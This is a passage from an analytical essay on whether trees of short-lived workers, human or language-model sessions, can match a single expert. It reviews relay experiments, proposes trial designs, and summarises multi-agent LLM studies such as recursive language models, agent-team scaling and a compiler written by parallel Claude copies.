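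The same difficulty can arise with only two people. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows the law. Both want a good contract, but sceptics would expect an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better one, even though people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries. Sceptics accept that some work divides well, as on production lines and in competitive markets, but argue that a general method for solving problems has to divide almost everything, including the subproblems, and that one part that can't be divided may be enough to stop it.

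*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) describes a later experiment that is relevant to the example of the lawyer. People who lacked the knowledge to answer certain questions well were given an unreliable language model to talk to. They answered exam questions and, under a time limit, questions about long texts. They did substantially better with the model than they or the model did alone. This shows that partners with different knowledge can help each other through conversation. It doesn't refute the sceptics' prediction that such a pair would fall short of an expert with both kinds of knowledge. The experiment also didn't require anyone to split questions among short-lived workers.

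Supporters reply that employees in real organisations compete for promotion and budgets, while the copies of one helpful person in a tree presumably want the same thing. In economic models, many of the inefficiencies of firms come from people having different interests, and those inefficiencies should largely disappear in a tree.

Even people with the same goals need to know what matters to each other. One group of housemates, who trusted each other to be honest, spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating rules about takeaway food and meeting friends. They avoided most of this negotiation by having everyone pay the house a dollar for each small unit of infection risk they took. From the price, each person could tell how much a risk mattered to the others, which they had not learned from good intentions alone. Some sceptics also report many coordination problems at companies of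 about 20 people who mostly shared the same aims.

Size is less clearly an advantage. If every worker can consult two others, a hundred layers give a tree with about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, far more than any company has employed. Supporters think such a tree could use strategies that need more labour than any real organisation has. Nobody has observed an organisation remotely that large, so comparisons with real organisations call for caution, whether they favour the tree or not. The difference in size isn't evidence that the tree would avoid the problems of ordinary bureaucracies.

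The best reply is that Ought's relay players had to work out how to take notes while the clock was running, and most had little practice. In a tree of copies, one person could spend years learning to split questions and write notes, and every copy would start with that skill. At least one prominent sceptic accepts this difference and thinks testing it with people should be a high priority.

Saunders develops this idea by distinguishing a tree of ordinary hired workers from one whose workers follow a manual written by specialists. His concern is mainly safety, but the distinction also applies to competence. Listing a German translation of every possible ten-word English sentence would be impractical, yet people can learn to translate any of them. Similarly, trained workers could apply a good general method to questions that the specialists never saw. Ought gave its judges instructions but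 had no mature method to teach them.

A manual also makes success harder to interpret, because some of the credit belongs to the specialists who wrote it. The specialists would also have to anticipate many of the important mistakes, and people were appealing partly because they could notice problems nobody had anticipated.

The experiments therefore support the sceptics on a fairly narrow point. Strangers with ten minutes and little training lose a lot of time catching up, and people who see only isolated steps miss things that would be clear in context. Since companies have similar trouble even with experienced full-time staff, it seems reasonable to expect that decomposing complicated work will take extra time and lead people to miss things. Neither the experiments nor the companies' experience shows that trained workers would stall, especially if they had a full day.

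### A fairer trial

A better trial would vary only the worker's lifetime. Suppose each team has 40 working hours to learn an invented branch of mathematics from a textbook and take an exam. Nobody can already know the subject or look up the answers. The chapters build on one another, and a pilot study has shown that a suitable person working alone usually needs about 30 hours to pass, so a worker with eight hours can't master the whole subject.

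The workers take turns and share a folder where they can keep notes and leave jobs for others. On the exam, they must solve new problems and correct plausible explanations that contain mistakes. Everyone comes from the same pool of applicants and is randomly assigned to a team.

| Worker lifetime | Workers per team | Handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 240 | 239 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 39 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 4 |
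| 40 hours (one person alone, over five days) | 1 | 0 |

With 25 teams of each type, the trial needs 4,000 hours of work. If 80% of the solo workers and 40% of the ten-minute teams passed, the trial would detect the difference almost nine times in ten. If 60% of the ten-minute teams passed instead, it would miss the difference about two times in three.

The trial also needs 7,150 people, since nobody who has worked on the subject can start again as a newcomer. To answer the complaint about untrained workers, each person could first spend two hours practising splitting problems and writing notes on a different subject. That would add 14,300 hours, including 12,000 to train the ten-minute workers, who would then do only 1,000 hours of work. A real tree would need far less training time, because it would use copies of one person, who would have to be trained only once.

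Before the trial, supporters and sceptics should both write down the results they expect. The percentages below are invented examples of how many teams might pass in each case.

| 10 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours | Alone | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Short lifetimes cost little on this subject |
| 0% | 40% | 75% | 80% | Catching up takes up much of a short lifetime |
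| 0% | 5% | 10% | 80% | Even a few handovers lose too much, so the notes or the arrangement need work |
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% | The subject is too hard to learn in 40 hours, so the trial can't test decomposition |

If the second pattern appeared, the experimenter could give new ten-minute teams 80 hours, then 160. Rising scores would suggest slow progress. If the scores stayed at zero and new workers spent the full ten minutes reading notes, a stall would be more likely. The notes should distinguish slow progress from a stall better than the scores do, because they record what each worker learned and passed on. The experimenter would still have to check whether a better index or shorter notes fixed the problem.

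The first pattern would support the proponents' view, but only for a subject that a person can learn in about a week. Relativity takes years to learn, and its hardest step may need far more background than any step in the invented subject. A team of 240 is also much smaller than the trees in the threshold claim, and no finite number of successes can show that larger trees would reach every capability. The trial would not test security either, unless some of the notes came from someone trying to mislead the others.

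Another limitation is that the teams would consist of different people. This might help them, because one member could notice what another had missed, whereas copies share their blind spots, or hurt them, because people understand their own notes more easily than a stranger's. The relay participant found that working with strangers felt much like returning to one's own project after a break. An experimenter could test this by having one person return to their own notes after several months, but that person would still remember some of the subject, so the trial would not show what 240 fresh copies could do.

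## What experiments with language models have shown

The trial described above needs thousands of people who have never seen the subject. Language models make such trials much cheaper because each session (one continuous run of a model) starts with no memory of earlier ones, and a researcher can run as many as the budget allows.

### A session as a short-lived worker

A session can continue only until its text fills the model's context window, the most text the model can read at once. For GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, the limit was 272,000 tokens. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) found in *Recursive Language Models* that GPT-5's answers got worse long before its window was full, especially on complex tasks. The only information that carries over to the next session is what earlier ones left in files or messages.

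Some systems follow the pattern of a consultation tree closely. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes models that open a separate context for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer. In the version defined by *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model reads only the newest context. The context that posed the subproblem waits without using up any of its lifetime, as Ought preferred for people.

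A language model's session is limited by the amount of text it can hold rather than by time. GPT-5's window holds about 200,000 English words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need over 13 hours to read that much, while a model may need only minutes. An experimenter who wants a model to imitate a person working for ten minutes therefore has to limit its tokens instead of its time.

A more important difference is that the model has been trained on much of what people have written. If a tree of current models writes Christiano's relativity textbook, it may only be reproducing material from other books. Failures can be more informative. If sessions of a model already trained on a subject still can't combine their work, missing knowledge is probably not the reason.

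### Letting a model divide its own work

In early experiments, researchers chose how to divide the tasks. In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei used amplification to train neural networks on algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The networks learned from targets made by combining their own answers to easier questions. In 2021, OpenAI applied a similar idea to books. A model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the whole book.

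Zhang and colleagues' system stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment and gives the top-level session only the input's length, a short extract and instructions for reading more. The session then writes its own program to split the input into parts and call a model on any number of them. The variable works much like a pointer in Christiano's meta-execution.

The researchers also varied how many levels of calls the system could use. At depth 0 the model can write programs but can't call other sessions. At depth 1 it can call ordinary sessions, and at depths 2 and 3 those sessions can make further calls. The table gives scores out of 100 for two models.

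| Task | Top-level model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare nearly all pairs of entries | GPT-5 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Classify and count nearly all entries | GPT-5 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Combine facts from 1,000 documents | GPT-5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
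| | Qwen3-Coder | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Answer questions about program code | GPT-5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder both scored only 0.1 on the task with pairs when they had to read the input directly. GPT-5 improved with every extra level of depth, while Qwen3-Coder stayed at around 20. Higher spending doesn't explain GPT-5's improvement, since the average cost of a query fell from $0.69 at depth 0 to $0.39 at depth 3.

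This looks like the pattern the threshold claim predicts, but it is weak evidence. The task has only 20 questions, and on the task with documents, Qwen3-Coder gained more from extra levels than GPT-5 did. Depth also limits only the number of levels in the tree, not the number of sessions. The GPT-5 tree wasn't made of identical copies, because GPT-5 wrote the top-level program and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls.

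Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's poor results at greater depth to mistakes in its program syntax. A mistake in one session can produce a failed output that spoils the work of the session above. This problem is fairly shallow, and training may reduce it. The researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 selected examples of Qwen3-Coder using the system, and its median improvement over ordinary Qwen3-8B on the four tasks was 28%. A tree that seems to have reached a ceiling may therefore be limited only by its models' lack of training in using the system.

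In another of their tests, GPT-5.2's score depended heavily on how the problems were split. Working alone, it solved 38.7% of a set of long reasoning problems. It solved 50.6% when it could call other sessions, and 65.6% with the researchers' hints about how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems, letting it make calls reduced its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and the hints raised it to 32.0%. GPT-5.2 could evidently solve many of the parts but often didn't find a good way to divide the whole, so some of the improvement came from the people who wrote the hints.

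### More agents on the same budget

An agent is a model session that can use tools and act over many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In one kind, the agents worked separately and pooled their results without checking them. In the other three, the agents had a coordinator, discussed the task as equals, or did both. The study tested 260 combinations and gave teams and single agents equal budgets.

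Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where different agents could look into company filings, news and operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, teams whose members worked separately did 70% worse than a single agent. Making an object there might take three actions, but one team assigned an agent to look up the recipe and another to check supplies that everyone could already see, so only one agent was doing necessary work. Across all teams and tasks, teams performed about the same as a single agent on average.

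Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. Teams whose members worked separately failed 63% of their tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents.

Their best-known result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent has less room to improve on any test with a maximum score, so the larger gains for weaker agents don't necessarily contradict the threshold claim.

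The evidence for a boundary at 45% is also thin. The figure is a ratio of two regression coefficients, and the one for team size alone is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for the saturation effect is no longer reliable once the researchers allow for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. They still call saturation their most robust finding, but the main term that remains reliable is the single agent's score, which mostly measures how easy the tasks are. However, the rule correctly described 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the two sets of computer tasks.

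*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the rule on customer service. With one customer simulator, single agents did better than teams at every level of ability. But only two cases were clearly below 45%, and with a different simulator, a tie near 45% became a ten-point lead for the team.

Other studies find losses even in small groups. In *CooperBench* (2026), two programming agents that had to coordinate did worse than one agent doing the same work. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. *MECoBench* (2026) gave one to five agents in simulated physical environments a fixed total number of steps. As agents were added, performance rose, then levelled off and fell.

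Some reported gains from teamwork may also come only from making more attempts. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and a vote among several independent answers was also tested. In 53 of these, the team had no advantage over the vote. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often teamwork helps in general.

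None of these losses demonstrates a stall, because the threshold claim allows total work to grow, while splitting a fixed budget among more agents leaves less for each one. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, separate these two effects mathematically. They consider a tree of majority votes, like the noisy gates described earlier, in which each worker reads messages from b workers below it.

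Suppose every layer multiplies a small advantage over guessing by α. With N workers at the bottom, the tree has log N / log b layers, which multiply the advantage by Nˢ, where s = log α / log b. If each worker's budget stays the same, a larger tree does better whenever α is above 1. But suppose a single agent with budget x has an advantage of kxᵝ. If N workers share a total budget B, the tree's advantage is

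k(B/N)ᵝ × Nˢ = kBᵝ × Nˢ⁻ᵝ.

The tree therefore beats the single agent only if s is greater than β. With b = 3 and α = 1.2, s is about 0.17. If β is 0.3, extra workers still improve the tree, but a single agent with the same total budget does better.

Liu and colleagues' model also includes shared errors and misread messages. If γ is the share of the advantage that survives a message and ρ is the correlation between the messages a worker receives, reading three messages gives α = γ(1.5 − 0.5ρ). With γ = 0.8 and independent messages, α is 1.2. With a correlation of 0.6, it falls to 0.96, and the advantage fades in a deep tree. They checked the predicted boundaries only in simulations that follow the model's assumptions, so they haven't measured where real language models fall.

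### Stronger and weaker workers in larger groups

Kim and colleagues varied team size from one to nine agents for two Gemini models. The weaker one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents. The stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best with fewer than seven in teams without a coordinator, and in teams with one its gains shrank beyond five agents. Under the threshold claim, the weaker model should level off first, but this test also split a fixed budget among the agents.

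In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), researchers doubled the group from 10 to 20 agents without changing the number of rounds. Most models completed more tasks in total but worked less efficiently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency score fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%. Testing two group sizes can show that coordination gets harder in larger groups and that some models handle this better than others, but not whether any model's performance reaches a ceiling as the group grows.

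It also isn't clear which part of the work requires competence. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that when the coordinating model could reason at length, the size of its workers hardly mattered. With an 8-billion-parameter coordinator, the score was 23.0 with the smallest workers and 23.6 with workers nearly 20 times as large. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web research, where strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. Perhaps planning limits performance on some tasks and execution on others, but in a tree of identical copies, every worker has to be good enough at both.

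*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports a capability threshold for self-organisation in groups of 16 to 32 agents. Strong models did better when they organised themselves, while weaker models needed fixed roles. The researchers think a model benefits from self-organisation only if it can assess its own competence, reason through many steps and follow instructions precisely. Whether an overseer looks competent enough could therefore depend on how the agents are organised.

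Even a study with many group sizes can miss a stall if its formula rules one out. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a system of AI research agents, predicts the score of N subagents working for time t as

P(N, t) = 100g / (g + 1), where g = α log(γt + 1) log(βN + 1).

The researchers chose this form partly because it approaches 100 as N or t grows, but it can also fit scores that hardly change at any practical size. If β is 1 and ten subagents score 50, under this formula it would take more than two billion subagents to score 90 in the same time. To look for a ceiling, one would have to replace the 100 with a number estimated from the data.

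### What copies fail to tell each other

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment shows how a group can fail even when its members together have all the information they need. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had to choose one of four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six other criteria that favoured the right one.

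A single copy of the model that saw all the criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Five copies that debated the question did so only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In only 6% of cases, every copy mentioned all the information that it alone had seen, and most copies started out favouring the wrong candidate. A copy that favoured the wrong candidate switched only 4.4% of the time when the other four agreed with it.

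A larger model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did no better. It answered all 50 questions correctly when it saw all the criteria, and none when its copies had to share them with each other. 94% of the text it wrote was private reasoning that the other copies couldn't read. Both models are small by current standards. A group won't find the answer by talking for longer if no copy passes on the decisive fact, but a rule that every copy must first list its evidence might well solve the problem, since one copy can use the complete list.

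Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple formula for the limit of such discussions. Suppose that in each round a wrong copy becomes right with probability a, and a right copy becomes wrong with probability b. If p is the share of copies that are right, it changes by

(1 − p)a − pb.

The change is zero when p = a / (a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, this happens at 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66%, then to about 70%, and approaches 75%. A group that starts at 90% falls toward the same level. More rounds can't raise this limit, but better judgement can, because it increases a or reduces b. The limit reaches 100% only if right copies never change to wrong answers.

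A reliable outside check would have almost the same effect. If a test rejects nearly every harmful change, b is close to zero and the group can keep improving even if its members have poor judgement. The largest projects that language models have completed together relied heavily on such tests.

### A compiler and a port

A C compiler translates programs written in the language C into instructions a computer can run. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written one in two weeks, using nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 of computing (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor.

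Each session began with no memory of earlier ones and spent much of its time working out where the project stood, especially as the project grew. The agents kept notes on their progress, claimed tasks by creating files, and merged their changes into shared code, with no coordinator assigning the work. This arrangement is much closer to strong HCH than to a tree of questions, and together the sessions handled a project far too large for any one of them.

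Progress stopped when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test or program, but the kernel was one large task. All 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files compiled with Claude's compiler, so different agents could look for different bugs. Dividing the work differently removed what might have looked like a limit on the agents' ability.

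Later, the project slowed again, and Carlini found no solution. New features and bug fixes often broke parts that already worked. The agents also failed to write one component within Linux's 32-kilobyte limit, so their compiler still calls GCC for that step. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

Earlier models had reached their limits sooner. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real project, and earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Replacing the worker with a newer model raised the limit, as one would expect if the worker's competence set it. But Carlini doesn't say how many sessions the earlier models had, so his account doesn't show whether more sessions would have helped them.

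The agents had a lot of outside help. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback, and added stricter checks when the agents began to break working code. The agents could also compare their compiler with GCC, a finished one. They had no internet access, but they had presumably learned a great deal about compilers in training. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, describes the result as "a competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The agents' own contribution was mainly to divide, write and repair a large amount of code, which didn't require ideas missing from the textbooks.

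In 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. This project was larger but gave the agents even more to work from. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. Two adversarial reviews checked each set of changes.

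None of the code compiled at that point. Sumner had ruled out slow commands, including Rust's build tool, so the agents had done the rewriting without its feedback. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors then took around 12 hours. The first draft had few reported errors for its size, although fixing one error often reveals others. The whole port took 11 days. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner says he monitored the work for most of that time, reading outputs by hand and changing the instructions when something went wrong. He also had a test suite with a million assertions that worked whichever language Bun was written in.

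Sumner says Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, has used the Rust version of Bun since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. The port shows that many sessions can complete a very large task when the original program specifies what every part should do, but it doesn't test whether they could have designed Bun.

### Research without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents much less outside help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the work and rejected both results.

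This fits the view that models are better at carrying out a plan than at finding the right one. But the study covers only two papers, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way. It also tested what agents could do in six days, not how results change as a tree grows, so it can't show a stall.

With a compiler, a failed test gives an agent something definite to repair, but a research experiment can run perfectly and still be irrelevant to the question. In open research, unlike in the million-step puzzle, the workers have to judge for themselves which steps are worth taking. The threshold claim depends on whether enough of them can do that together.

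### How to measure the threshold

A more direct test would use several models of increasing ability, preferably from one family, and give each one trees of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sessions. Every session would last the same number of tokens, perhaps 20,000. The subject could again be an invented branch of mathematics, too large to learn in one session.

At each stage, all the models should get the same total amount of compute, so a model that uses half as much compute per session would get twice as many sessions. The total has to grow from one stage to the next, because otherwise the workers in larger trees would have shorter runs, as in most of the team experiments above.

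The comparison should also include a vote among independent attempts by the same model, using the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests a useful rule for such comparisons. We can credit a gain to communication only if the team beats a control that used at least as much of the relevant resources, and we can rule out such a gain if a control with no more resources than the team does at least as well.

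The sessions could leave notes and check each other's work, but they would have no compilers, tests, internet searches or human corrections. The experimenter would score only the final answers and hide the scores from the agents. A second set of trees could have access to a reliable test, and the difference between the two sets' scores would show how much the outside feedback contributed. Like the people in the earlier trial, the models should practise on another subject first.

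Such a trial is affordable. At the compiler project's average price per token, a 20,000-token session costs about 19 cents, so giving each of 160 tasks to a tree of 1,000 sessions would cost roughly $30,000 per model, not counting the smaller trees and the controls. The figure of 160 tasks comes from the earlier example with two known curves, so a real experiment would probably need more.

If the threshold claim is right, the weaker models' curves will flatten below the achievable score while the stronger models' curves keep rising. If a model seems to have stalled, the experimenter could look for the cause as with people, by lengthening the lifetimes and reading the notes. If every model had a ceiling, and the ceilings rose smoothly with ability, that would count against a sharp threshold in the range tested.
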